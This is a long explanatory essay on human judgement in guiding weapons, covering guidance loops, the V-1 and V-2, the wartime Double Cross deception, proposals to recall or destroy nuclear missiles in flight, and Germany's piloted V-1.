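# Human Judgement in the Guidance of Weapons: Piloted Missiles, Remote Control and Autonomous Terminal Guidance

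## What does it mean to guide a weapon, and where can a person stand in the process?

Weapon guidance is the steering of a bomb, missile or drone towards its target after launch. A gunner cannot influence a shell once it leaves the barrel, but a guided weapon can still change course. The US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, repeats an official joint committee's definition of a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle that moves above the earth's surface and contains a mechanism that can alter its path. This definition excludes missiles with a pilot inside, which Germany and Japan both built. It also does not specify who or what operates the mechanism, which can be a person with a radio set, a clockwork counter or a computer.

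### Shells, ballistic missiles and aircraft-projectiles

An unguided projectile, such as a stone, a shell or a simple rocket, is aimed only at the start, so any error in aim causes a miss that grows with distance. A barrel that points one degree to the side puts the shell about 17 metres wide at one kilometre and about 1.7 kilometres wide at 100 kilometres.

A ballistic missile is a rocket that, in its classic form, steers only while its engine burns. It then coasts, and its position, speed and direction when the engine stops largely determine where it lands. The German V-2 of 1944 was a ballistic missile. An aircraft-projectile, such as the German V-1, is an aircraft that is itself the munition and flies one way. It has wings and an engine that normally runs for most of the flight, so it can correct its course until impact if it carries something to guide it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Russian cruise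 missiles* similarly contrasts the wingless rocket, which flies beyond the atmosphere like a cannon shell, with the cruise missile, which relies on wings and stays inside the atmosphere.

"Aircraft-projectile" is a literal translation of the Russian *samolyot-snaryad*, from *samolyot* (aeroplane) and *snaryad* (shell or projectile). The diqt dictionary entry *самолёт-снаряд* marks the word as archaic and military, translates it as "buzz bomb" or "cruise missile", and gives *krylataya raketa* ("winged rocket") as the modern replacement. It is harder to establish when the term changed. The Russian magazine Наука и техника ("Science and Technology", 2013) uses the old word for the V-1 and reports that the Soviet Union decided to build a similar system after news of the German tests arrived in early 1944. But a modern writer's usage doesn't prove which term Soviet engineers used at the time.

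Soviet designations are better evidence. According to 16va.be's *KS-7*, a history of one Soviet missile family, the KS-1 anti-ship missile, first test-fired in 1952, took its letters from *krylatyy snaryad*, "winged projectile". Its land-attack descendant entered service in March 1957 as the FKR-1, in which KR stands for *krylataya raketa*. So the new term had reached official names by 1957. Some English pages based on Russian originals still use the old one. Missilery.info's *COP-1 "Comet" cruise missile*, for example, calls the KS-1's weapon system a "projectile aircraft".

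The English names also changed over time. The historian Kenneth Werrell notes in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (1985) that Americans of the First World War said "aerial torpedo". Monash University's *The 'Aerial Target' and 'Aerial Torpedo' in the USA* explains that the name came from the idea of an airborne counterpart to the naval torpedo. Landis recalls in *Looking Back*, a piece from a US Air Force history office, that after 1945 most people said "winged missiles".

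The Russian compound is the most exact of these terms. The KS-1's designers gave it a cockpit, flaps and retractable wheels to test its controls, and the test pilot Amet-Khan Sultan first flew it in January 1951. It made about 150 piloted flights before its first real firing, which failed.

### The guidance loop

Every guided weapon depends on a cycle that repeats throughout the guided part of the flight:

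1. A sensor measures something about the weapon, such as its heading, height or position, and in some weapons the direction of the target as well.
2. A person or a device compares the measurement with what it ought to be. The difference is the error.
3. The person or device works out a correction.
4. Fins, rudders or vanes move, the weapon turns, and the sensor measures again.

Each correction can be imperfect because the next cycle addresses the remaining error. A driver keeping a car in its lane makes such corrections many times a minute without noticing.

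A guidance loop can only correct an error that it measures. Suppose a weapon steers by a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its direction and so gives a steady reference for heading. If a crosswind pushes the weapon sideways, its nose still points the right way, so the loop measures no error and the weapon drifts off course. A weapon that measures its own position can correct for the wind, but it will still miss a lorry that has driven away. To follow a moving target, the weapon must sense the target or receive updates on its position.

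Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz distinguish two kinds of guided weapon in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some, such as satellite-guided bombs, go to a place, while others go to a target that they recognise by its heat, noise or radar reflection.

Part of the guidance loop can be outside the weapon. In command guidance, a person or computer elsewhere works out the correction and sends it by radio, wire or optical fibre. Whoever gives the orders must know where the weapon is, whether by watching it directly, tracking it by radar or receiving pictures from its camera. If the link fails, the loop is broken. In homing, the weapon's own sensor follows the target and the whole loop runs on board. A passive sensor receives what the target gives off, while an active one sends out a signal, usually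 radar, and detects the echo.

Lock-on is the moment when the sensor or software begins to follow one particular object. If it happens before launch, the person firing can check which object that is. If it happens after launch, the weapon flies some distance before its sensor starts working. Scharre and Horowitz write that a fighter pilot firing a long-range missile this way has to make sure that, when the sensor comes on, the only aircraft in its field of view are the ones he means to hit. His control over the result then depends on tactics and timing, and a mistaken guess about where other aircraft will be goes uncorrected.

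### Launch, midcourse and terminal phase

A flight normally has three phases. In the launch phase the weapon gets clear of its launcher and onto its course. During the long midcourse phase it only has to get near the target. In the terminal phase it closes on the target.

A different person or machine can run the loop in each phase, as with the Soviet KS-7, the missile of the FKR-1 system. A booster rocket drove it off a ramp and it climbed to a preset height. An autopilot held its heading and height at about 900 kilometres an hour while a ground station measured its distance by radio and directed the flight. When the missile came close to the target, the station sent the order to dive, and the equipment on board took over. 16va.be gives a maximum range of 125 kilometres. At cruising speed, the missile would cover that distance in a little over eight minutes and the last kilometre in four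 seconds.

Those four seconds matter a good deal for human judgement because a camera or homing sensor gets its best view of the target at the end of the flight, when a person has the least time to use it. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a cruise missile, by contrast, can be in the air for several hours, and its controllers may have no current picture of the target just before impact. They decide based on the nature of the target and what they expect to be around it.

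The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The Soviet S-5, which replaced the KS-7, had a CEP of three to four kilometres, so half the missiles would miss by more than that. CEP alone does not show how much more. If the misses scatter equally in all directions around the aim point, following a bell curve, the share that lands within a distance *r* is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²). With a CEP of three kilometres, 15 missiles in 16 fall within six kilometres. CEP also does not measure whether the aim point was correct, so a weapon with a CEP of two metres can still hit the wrong house.

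### Choosing, calling off and steering

Controlling a weapon involves at least three tasks. Somebody chooses the target. While the weapon is on its way, somebody may decide whether to let it continue or to abort by diverting, disarming or destroying it. Somebody or something also steers it.

A taxi ride shows the difference between choosing a destination, steering towards it and being able to change it on the way. The passenger names the address and the driver steers. If someone phones halfway there to cancel dinner, she can ask the driver to turn round. If software replaces the driver, as in Scharre and Horowitz's example of a self-driving car, a person still picks the destination. If the passenger also has no phone or stop button, she still chooses the address but can't act on anything she learns afterwards.

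The same division applies to weapons, and different people often perform the tasks. An officer who never sees the missile can choose its target, an operator can steer it, and a commander can order the operator to break off. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A toaster and a land mine both work by simple mechanical switches without human involvement once set, but they raise different problems because they perform different tasks.

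The paper's list of the tasks in an attack runs from finding and identifying targets to the detonation, but it omits calling the attack off. The paper later treats the ability to do so as a property of certain munitions, such as the Block IV version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which controllers can retarget in flight through a communications link. The decision to continue or abort should be listed separately because it requires fresh information about the target, a way to reach the weapon, and time to use both, none of which good steering supplies.

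### Four places for a person

A person can sit aboard the weapon, steer it remotely over a link, or supervise while the machine steers, with the power to abort. The person's role can also end at launch, once they have chosen the target and the moment. Each position leaves a different share of the three tasks to the person.

| Place of the person | Choosing the target | Calling off the attack | Steering |
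|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard the weapon | Can change it in flight | Possible until the last moments | Yes |
| At the far end of a link | Can change it while the link holds | Possible while the link holds | Yes, while the link holds |
| Supervising | Before launch, or only through general rules | Possible while link and time allow | No |
| Only before launch | Before launch | Impossible | No |

The arrangement in the last row is by far the oldest. Scharre and Horowitz say that it has been the norm since the sling and stone, and that only weapons with communications links have let people redirect or abort a projectile in flight. They also argue that guided weapons have given people more control over the use of force, because a military that can hit one building no longer needs to carpet-bomb a city. That is true of control over where the explosion happens, but not of the ability to stop an attack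 when the facts change.

By the end of the First World War, engineers had tried three of the four places with aerial torpedoes. In the United States, Peter Hewitt and Elmer Sperry began work in 1915 on an aircraft with automatic controls. On 12 September 1916, Sperry's son Lawrence rode in a seaplane that climbed to a set height, held its course, flew a set distance and dived under automatic control, and he took over before it hit the water. In Britain, A. M. Low worked on control by radio. At his demonstration in March 1917, the first machine crashed at once, and the second dived towards the spectators and came down about three yards from Low and his controls. The US Army's Kettering Bug had nobody aboard and no link to the ground. A counter measured the distance flown, then cut the ignition and folded the wings. On 4 October 1918, a Bug flew in wide circles for 45 minutes, covered more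 than 60 miles and crashed 20 to 25 miles from its launch point, and nobody on the ground could bring it back. Werrell counts eight successes in 36 American launches, and the navy's single success was a flight of 1,000 yards.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on modern weapons usually describe a person's role with three phrases. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", it acts by itself and nobody can intervene. These general definitions, from Scharre and Horowitz, are less precise than they sound when applied to an actual missile.

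When a pilot locks a homing missile onto an enemy aircraft and fires it with no means of recalling it, nobody can intervene during the flight, so by the general definitions the human is out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz still class such a weapon as "in the loop", because for weapons they apply the phrases only to selecting and engaging specific targets, and a person selected this one. Both labels are correct because the first describes control of the missile in flight and the second describes the choice of target.

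The word "loop" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the guidance loop or the loop of human decisions. An operator who steers a missile by radio towards a target that someone else picked is inside the guidance loop but may have had no part in the decision to attack. The pilot with the homing missile took part in that decision but is outside the guidance loop.

"On the loop" is no clearer, because it suggests a supervisor who can stop a bad shot, which may not be possible. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries have defensive systems in this class, such as the American Aegis and Patriot, which can engage incoming missiles under human supervision because a person would be too slow to approve each shot. They concede that the supervisors may be unable to intervene before a mistaken engagement. The supervisors can, however, shut the system down before it makes another.

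Definitions also differ between authors. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on AI in the US Department of Defense, quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. This definition lets the machine select the target if a person gives the order, whereas Scharre and Horowitz's requires the person to decide which targets to engage. An operator who approves whatever target the software proposes easily meets the first definition, but meets the second only if approval counts as a decision.

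DiNapoli argues that the concept of the loop suited simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful, and that finding a human in or on the loop mostly provides comfort. The concept's vagueness has affected public debate. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop when no such rule exists.

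For a single missile, though, "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are still useful terms if we specify the task. A pilot who locks on and fires is in the loop for choosing the target but out of it for steering the missile and calling off the attack.

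## Why could the first long-range weapons not be corrected or called back after launch?

Between June 1944 and March 1945 Germany fired nearly 12,000 V-1 and V-2 missiles at Britain, and nobody could correct or recall them once they were properly on their way. A V-2 had no working means of steering after its engine stopped, about a minute into a flight of some five minutes. A V-1 had working wings, rudder and engine until it reached the target area, so radio steering was possible in principle, but the Germans built it without radio control.

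### The V-1: a compass, a barometer and a counter

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that usually crossed the English coast at a height of 600 to 900 metres and a speed of about 550 kilometres an hour. A magnetic compass supplied its heading, gyroscopes detected when the nose swung away from that heading, and a compressed-air autopilot moved the rudder to correct the error. A barometric device, which measured height by air pressure, controlled the altitude.

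A small propeller, turned by the airflow, controlled how far the missile flew. According to Werrell, it armed the warhead after about 60 kilometres. After a preset number of turns, it fired two detonators, which locked the rudder and elevators and released spoilers, hinged plates on the tail that tipped the missile into a dive. The dive usually cut off the fuel, although The National Archives points out that many people wrongly believe the engine stopped first and the missile then fell. Londoners learned that an explosion would follow soon after the engine fell silent.

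None of this equipment sensed the ground. The autopilot held a heading, and the propeller measured the distance flown through the air, which equals the distance over the ground only when there is no wind. For a small heading error, the sideways miss is roughly the range multiplied by the error in radians, so an error of one degree (0.0175 radians) produces a miss of 3.5 kilometres over a range of 200 kilometres.

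Wind could cause a larger error than that. At 555 kilometres an hour, a V-1 needed almost 22 minutes to fly 200 kilometres. Launch crews could allow for the forecast wind, but a crosswind only 5 metres per second stronger than forecast would carry the missile 6.5 kilometres to the side. A headwind stronger than forecast by the same amount would make it dive 6.5 kilometres short, because the propeller would reach its preset count too early.

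The Germans had considered correcting such errors by radio, and Werrell writes that experts thought some form of radio control necessary over the long distance from Germany to Britain. After Germany captured France in 1940, the missiles could be launched much closer to England, and radio control no longer seemed necessary. The design that went ahead in 1942 used cheap materials and a simple autopilot. Hitler wanted it as a terror weapon to retaliate for the bombing of German cities, so it did not need to hit any particular building.

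### How accurate was the V-1?

In a July 1943 test, a V-1 flew about 245 kilometres and came down less than a kilometre from its target. Mass-produced missiles did much worse. Between August and November 1944 the Germans tested 258 of them and counted a shot as a success if it landed within 30 kilometres of the aim point at a range of 225 kilometres, or within 15 kilometres at a range of 100. Even without enemy fire, only 31.4 per cent succeeded. The Germans attributed at least 35 per cent of the failures to premature crashes.

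The most careful study of the V-1's accuracy in combat is Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, which maps the impacts from wartime British records. They estimate a circular error probable (CEP, the radius within which half the bombs fall) of 12.5 kilometres around Tower Bridge, which most histories give as the aim point. British analysts during the war measured from the average point of impact and obtained similar figures, from 11.3 to 12.9 kilometres.

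Both calculations exclude the worst shots. Evans and Delaney counted only missiles that struck the London Civil Defence Region, which has the same area as a circle of about 24 kilometres' radius, and the wartime analysts ignored any that landed more than 48 kilometres from central London. The study's totals allow a rough correction. Of the 10,386 V-1s launched at Britain, 7,573 flew well enough to threaten it, and the defences destroyed 3,986 of those. That left 3,587, of which 2,420, about two thirds, hit the London region. If the region is treated as a circle, the bell-curve formula gives a CEP of about 19 kilometres. London is not a circle and a few of the missiles had other targets, but this figure is a better guide than either calculation to what a launch crew could expect.

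Even a CEP of 10 kilometres would have ruled out aiming at anything small. The chance of landing within 100 metres of the aim point would have been 1 − 2^(−(0.1/10)²), or about 1 in 14,000. Germany would have had to launch more V-1s than it sent to Britain in the entire campaign to expect one such hit.

London, however, was enormous. Evans and Delaney found that 40 per cent of the missiles that reached the region fell on the County of London, its densely populated core, which made up 16 per cent of the area. They argue that the V-1 was accurate enough for its purpose because a missile that missed one neighbourhood would hit another. This is persuasive as an account of the damage, since V-1s killed 6,184 civilians in Britain, but it also means that the choice of target made up for the poor guidance. A weapon with a CEP of 12 kilometres is accurate enough only if the attacker is willing to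 treat a whole city as the target.

The V-1 was also easier to defeat because no one controlled it in flight. It flew straight and level whatever happened around it. On 23 June 1944 Flying Officer K. Collis flew his Spitfire alongside one, put his wing beneath the missile's wing and flipped it over. This upset the gyroscopes and the missile crashed, whereas a human pilot might have rolled level again. The British could also rearrange their defences without the missiles changing their behaviour in response. They moved the anti-aircraft guns to the coast in July, and on the night of 27 August they destroyed 90 of the 97 missiles reported.

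### The V-2: one minute of steering

The V-2 was a rocket about 14 metres long that weighed nearly 13 tons at launch. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of its wartime defence, describes its controls. The rocket left the ground vertically and tilted gradually towards the target while its engine burned. A preset system of gyroscopes kept it at the planned angle by moving two sets of vanes, one behind the fins and the other in the exhaust. The Germans could also guide the early climb with a radio beam, but only where the terrain allowed it.

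The range depended on stopping the engine exactly when the rocket reached the necessary tilt and speed. Either a ground station sent a radio signal to stop the engine, or an integrating accelerometer on board stopped it at a preset speed. The accelerometer measured acceleration and added it up over time to give the speed.

After that the rocket coasted. Its exhaust vanes had nothing to deflect, and for most of the remaining flight the air was too thin for its fins to have much effect. According to the official history, remote control later in the flight was theoretically possible, but the Germans did not attempt it. It would have required a radio receiver and either something to push the rocket sideways in near-vacuum or control surfaces that could correct a large error during the last seconds of its fall through the atmosphere.

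The mathematics shows how much depended on that one moment. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the earth, a projectile that starts at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Because the speed is squared, a small percentage error in speed causes twice that percentage error in range:

Δ*R* ≈ 2*R* × Δ*v*/*v*

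To travel 300 kilometres, the rocket has to reach about 1,700 metres per second, and at that speed each extra metre per second carries it about 350 metres too far. If the rocket is still gaining 50 metres per second every second when the engine stops, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 5 metres per second and moves the impact by about 1.75 kilometres. Near 45 degrees, an error of one degree in the angle of climb shortens a flight of 300 kilometres by only about 180 metres, but an error of one degree in direction moves the impact more than five kilometres to the side.

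Evans and Delaney give totals for the V-2 but do not calculate its CEP. Germany launched 1,403 at Britain. Of these, 1,054, about three quarters, landed in the country, and 517, about half of those that landed, hit the London region. If all 1,054 had been aimed at the centre of the region, their CEP would have been about 24 kilometres, roughly the region's radius. The true figure for shots at London was probably somewhat better, because the Germans also fired some V-2s at Norwich. The V-2 was not a precision weapon, although it cost far more than the V-1 and the German Army's Ordnance Branch had called for "long-range precision rockets" at the start of the programme.

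### Who told the Germans where the missiles fell?

A gunner who cannot steer a shell can still correct the next one if somebody reports where the last one landed. This is also a guidance loop, but it runs from one shot to the next instead of within a single flight. Neither the V-1 nor the V-2 had a camera or any other sensor that could confirm where it had hit, so the Germans needed observers in London, but the British controlled those observers.

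British intelligence had captured Germany's agents in Britain and was using them to send false information, an operation known as the Double Cross System. When the Germans asked their agents where the V-1s were landing, the British saw a chance to influence where they fell. The missiles were already tending to fall short, south-east of central London. If the agents reported that the missiles were flying too far, the Germans might shorten the range or at least leave it unchanged.

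Inventing explosions was risky because the Germans could check newspapers or neutral travellers' accounts. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, later described a neater method. The Germans knew when they had launched each missile, and so roughly when it should arrive. The agents could report a real impact in north-west London but give the time of another missile that had fallen short. A German officer comparing this report with his launch records would conclude that the missile that fell short had flown too far.

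The plan was morally troubling because it involved directing missiles away from some Londoners and towards others. Werrell reports that statisticians expected to prevent 12,000 casualties a month if they could move the average impact six miles to the south-east. The expected reduction came from differences in population density. In 1944 the inner boroughs north of the Thames had about 10,400 people per square kilometre, and those to the south had about 6,800. Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Home Security, opposed the idea and persuaded the cabinet but not Churchill, and the deception went ahead. By the end of the campaign the southern boroughs had received 3.8 missiles per square kilometre and the northern ones 2.4.

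The Germans had evidence that contradicted the agents. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters that let the launching regiment estimate where they came down, and these estimates showed the missiles falling short. The regiment's commander, Colonel Max Wachtel, trusted the agents and decided that the transmitters were faulty. The Germans also used death notices in London newspapers to estimate the average point of impact, and came within a mile and a half of the true point until the authorities closed off that source in July. Aerial photographs would have settled the question, but the Luftwaffe could not get them.

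Historians disagree about whether the deception changed where the missiles fell. Werrell shows that it affected where the Germans believed they fell. The true average point of impact was about four miles south-south-east of Tower Bridge, while the German plots based on agents' reports placed it almost exactly on target. Evans and Delaney, who put the average 5.6 kilometres south of the bridge, in Dulwich, doubt that the deception had any significant effect on the impacts. German missile officers said after the war that they had never changed their aim point, and an error of 5.6 kilometres is less than 4 per cent of the distance flown, within the guidance system's specifications. Evans and Delaney also point out that nobody has found a German document that defines the aim point, so Dulwich may not have been an error.

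These positions can be reconciled, because the deception did not need to make the Germans change anything. The missiles were already falling short, and an officer who believed they were landing on target had no reason to lengthen their range. We would therefore expect testimony that the aim never changed if the deception worked, but also if the Germans had never intended to make corrections. The surviving records do not show what Wachtel would have done with accurate reports.

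### Correcting the aim and changing one's mind

A person can be kept in control of a weapon's flight for two separate reasons: to steer it or to call it off. The Germans strongly wanted to correct the aim of their missiles, which led them, among other things, to build a V-1 with a cockpit. They had little interest in calling one off, since London was a fixed target that they had decided to bombard for months.

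In the nuclear era, better instruments reduced the need for a person to correct a weapon's aim, but a mistaken launch would have far worse consequences than before.

Inertial guidance, which developed from the same principle as the V-2's gyroscopes and accelerometer, reduced the need for correction after launch. Accelerometers measure every push on the missile in three directions, and gyroscopes keep track of which way those directions point. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, adds up the speeds to get the position, and steers until the missile is on a path that will carry it to the target. The missile needs no beam or signal from the ground, so an enemy has nothing to jam.

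Accuracy depends on the instruments. An accelerometer that is wrong by a thousandth of the earth's gravity builds up a speed error of 0.6 metres per second over a one-minute burn, which moves the impact by about 200 metres at a range of 300 kilometres. Intercontinental missiles burn for longer and fly much farther, so they need far better instruments. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a sociological history of nuclear missile guidance, argues that the instruments improved because particular laboratories and military services wanted better ones and fought for the money, not as a natural result of technical progress. By the end of the Cold War, published estimates put the CEP of the best American missiles at around 100 metres, less than a hundredth of the V-1's.

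Apart from a few later warheads whose sensors matched the target area against a stored image, these missiles still had no information about the target beyond its coordinates. For a missile silo or a city, coordinates were enough, and a human pilot could hardly have improved the aim. But an inertial system works without outside signals, so it provides no channel for calling the missile back.

### Bombers that turn back

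The United States could already recall its manned nuclear bombers. From the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, used a procedure known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control". On a warning of attack, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets, but the crews had to turn back at a point outside enemy territory unless they received a valid order to continue.

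This arrangement is safe because the bombers came home if they heard nothing, including when the radio failed. A missile with a radio-operated destruct system continues its attack if the signal fails to arrive. A radio failure can therefore have opposite results in the two systems, even if their radios are equally reliable.

Another argument for bombers is that they give a president more time to decide. Missiles can reach the United States from the other side of the world in 30 minutes and from submarines close to the coast in 15, according to a 2018 article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows nuclear policy. A president who fears that a missile attack will destroy his own missiles on the ground may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch them, and he cannot call them back. A bomber cruising at 900 kilometres an hour takes about ten hours to cover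 9,000 kilometres. The president can send the bombers off at once to protect them from an attack on their bases, then spend hours finding out whether the warning was real.

The same slowness is a disadvantage for bombers as a deterrent. They have to survive on the ground, take off in time and get through air defences, while a missile in a submarine faces none of these problems. Keeping bombers in the air all the time avoids the danger on the ground but risks crashes. SAC bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, contaminating both places with plutonium, and the United States then stopped its routine airborne alert. Recalling a bomber also can't stop weapons its crew has already released, and a long-range cruise missile can be released hours before it explodes.

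### Could a missile be destroyed after launch?

If bombers are too vulnerable and missiles can't be called back, one compromise is a missile that its owner can destroy in flight. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes such a system in detail. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, started from the fact that safety officers routinely have the power to blow up test missiles that go off course, while no missile carrying a real nuclear warhead had a similar device. One safety officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile on its third test.

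Frankel also found what looks like a legal obligation to have one. In the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and interviewed former officials, but found no official study of how to do this.

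Frankel's proposed system has five steps. Sensors detect a launch, a control centre receives the report, somebody with the proper authority decides whether to abort, satellites relay a coded destruct signal to the missile, and the government informs the country where it would have landed. He argued that only the people who can order a launch should be able to order the missile's destruction, since they alone can say whether the launch was authorised. He calculated that a satellite transmitter of just 12 watts or so would be strong enough to send the signal.

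It was harder to convince the country under threat. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the other side's radar would still show an incoming missile, and its leaders might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the missile destroyed in a way that they could verify for themselves. Blowing it up during its ascent would be cleanest, but the owner probably could not detect the launch, judge it and respond in time. A conventional explosion in space might look like a trick. The most convincing evidence would be a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, whose X-rays the other side's satellites could detect. Cruise missiles were simpler, because a signal could turn one towards the open sea and make it climb so that everyone could see it leaving.

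### What if the enemy sends the signal?

The standard reply is that an enemy might learn to use the destruct system, an argument SAC made decades before Frankel's article. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a post on a company website, quotes General Thomas Power, who headed SAC from 1957 to 1964, as saying that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would allow knowledgeable agents to "dud" the weapon. It also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that SAC refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in flight. An unauthorised launch would probably involve one missile or a few, while a stolen destruct code could disable the whole force when the country depended on it. Even the suspicion that the code had been stolen might tempt an enemy to attack.

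Frankel thought good design could deal with most of the danger. The destruct code would be a random number rather than a message, so intercepting one code would not help an enemy work out another. A 32-bit code has more than four billion possible values. If the missile's receiver accepts no more than 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random has about one chance in 43 million of finding the right one. Theft is a more realistic threat, and Frankel proposed storing the codes in different places and splitting each one into pieces, so that a spy would have to penetrate several centres.

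Frankel admitted that none of this could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel therefore proposed a second code to permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is the main concern. Once the president had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, the control centre would send this "disable code", making any stolen destruct code useless.

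This is a good answer for a deliberate launch, but it does not cover launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles because its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. This is the case in which leaders would most want to change their minds. Frankel believed that a destruct system would give them about 20 extra minutes, the flight time of their own missiles, to find out whether the warning was false. They can use those minutes only if the destruct mechanism remains active, so he excluded launch on warning from the situations in which the centre would send the disable code. For those 20 minutes the country would depend entirely on the secrecy of its codes, which SAC had refused to do.

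The other country might also see hundreds of missiles coming and launch its own on warning, before anyone aborted the attack, and destroying the first wave would then not prevent the war. Frankel mentioned a related objection, that a president who could abort missiles in flight might use them to "play chicken", but thought this unlikely given the previous 40 years. The proposal is much stronger for a single unauthorised missile, because its owner has every reason to destroy it, the other side can see that it is alone, and the two governments can talk while it is in the air.

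Frankel found that retired submarine commanders disliked both destruct systems and permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. They feared that the additional parts would make the weapons less reliable. If they had to choose, they tended to prefer the destruct system, because it did not stop a captain from firing and only allowed someone else to destroy the missile afterwards.

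American policy still concentrates on the period before launch. A more recent War on the Rocks article on nuclear command describes a system built to prevent use before the president has authorised it, with permissive action links among the first barriers. An Arms Control Association article, citing Air Force safety rules from January 2023, defends the land-based missile force against the charge that it might launch by accident. It points to the Air Force's studies of possible unauthorised launches and to software safeguards that make it much easier to block a launch than to start one, and quotes the Defense Department's claim that the alert system "prioritizes surety over speed".

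The 2018 article describes the president's launch procedure differently, as designed to let him respond rapidly when missiles may be minutes away. Both descriptions can be correct, because the safeguards are strict for a crew that tries to launch without orders but do little to slow a president who gives a valid order on the basis of a false warning. As a precaution against accidents, the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other in day-to-day operation, and American missiles have since pointed at the open ocean by default. A crew can restore the wartime targets quickly, so this protects against a missile that launches through a malfunction but not against one that people launch by mistake.

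## What did a pilot inside the weapon add, and at what cost?

In 1944 a pilot could recognise a ship from the air and steer an aircraft into it, which no automatic device in German or Japanese service could do. Germany converted about 175 V-1s to carry a pilot but never sent one into action. Japan sent several thousand men to crash into ships, most in ordinary aircraft and some in rocket-driven bombs and manned torpedoes. The Japanese attacks are therefore the only large test of how well a person could guide a one-way weapon from inside it.

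### The piloted V-1

The German weapon was the Fi 103R, code-named Reichenberg. It had a cramped cockpit just in front of the engine's air intake, and the pilot replaced the autopilot. A bomber would carry it towards the target and release it. Bunkermuseum Antwerpen's *Reichenberg* explains that the pilot was meant to make up for the V-1's poor accuracy, and that the weapon was intended for use against ships, land targets and Allied bombers, which the pilot would ram.

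Accounts disagree about whose idea the suicide squadron was. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, credits Captain Heinrich Lange, who thought of it in early 1943 and gathered volunteers before the test pilot Hanna Reitsch presented the scheme to senior officers. *Leonidas Squadron* (Cesar, 2016) credits Reitsch and the SS commando Otto Skorzeny, and says Lange joined them. In *Test Pilot Reitsch Pitches Suicide Squad to Hitler*, Reitsch raises the idea in 1944, while Hitler is giving her a medal. Reitsch and Skorzeny both published memoirs and had little reason to understate their roles.

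The accounts fit together fairly well if there were two proposals. Lange and Reitsch seem to have wanted a squadron of suicide pilots before anyone had chosen an aircraft. The Luftwaffe first chose a small Messerschmitt, the Me 328, but engine vibration delayed it. Skorzeny then played a large part in switching the project to the V-1.

Hitler resisted at first. *Hanna Reitsch's Kamikaze Dream* (Greenspun, 2024) quotes his objection that German history had no precedent for such attacks and the public would not stand for them. According to Cesar, Hitler also insisted that the pilots have some means of escape, and Skorzeny took the modified order to Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The designers had training and operational versions ready for testing within two weeks.

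In September 1944, the first pilot to fly in the tests at the Rechlin test centre accidentally threw off his canopy, lost control and crashed. Another pilot crashed the next day. Reitsch and another test pilot, Heinz Kensche, took over. The investigators concluded that pilots had been trying to land too slowly for an aircraft with such small wings. On 5 November, engine vibration shook the left wing off Kensche's trainer. He parachuted to safety, but Cartalana notes how much trouble even a skilled test pilot had getting out of the cockpit.

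The operational version would never land, so landing mattered only for training, and a pilot who found no target could not bring the weapon home. He could choose another target or steer towards open country, but in either case he would have to jump.

### The chance of baling out

The official plan was for the pilot to aim the weapon, throw off the canopy and parachute out just before impact. Monash University's *The 'Aerial Target' and 'Aerial Torpedo' in Germany* points out that the canopy would almost certainly have blocked the engine intake behind it, which left him almost no chance of survival. The usual estimate is one per cent.

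Even with a better exit, a pilot who got out five seconds before impact, in a dive at 800 kilometres an hour, would leave the weapon unsteered for the last 1.1 kilometres. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 50 metres in that time. The longer he stayed to correct the aim, the less chance he had of surviving.

The Germans insisted that their "self-sacrifice men" were different from Japanese suicide pilots. Monash University repeats their argument that the Japanese sealed their pilots' cockpits before take-off. This is hard to reconcile with the many Japanese pilots who flew back to base. The German volunteers also signed a declaration accepting that they would die on the mission. The escape route made the project acceptable to Hitler but was of very little use to the pilot.

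### Why Germany never used it

The planners had wanted piloted V-1s mainly to attack an invasion fleet. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, three months before the first test crash, and by autumn they were well established on land. In July Speer wrote to Hitler that using the men and machines in France would be a waste, and suggested Soviet power stations as targets instead.

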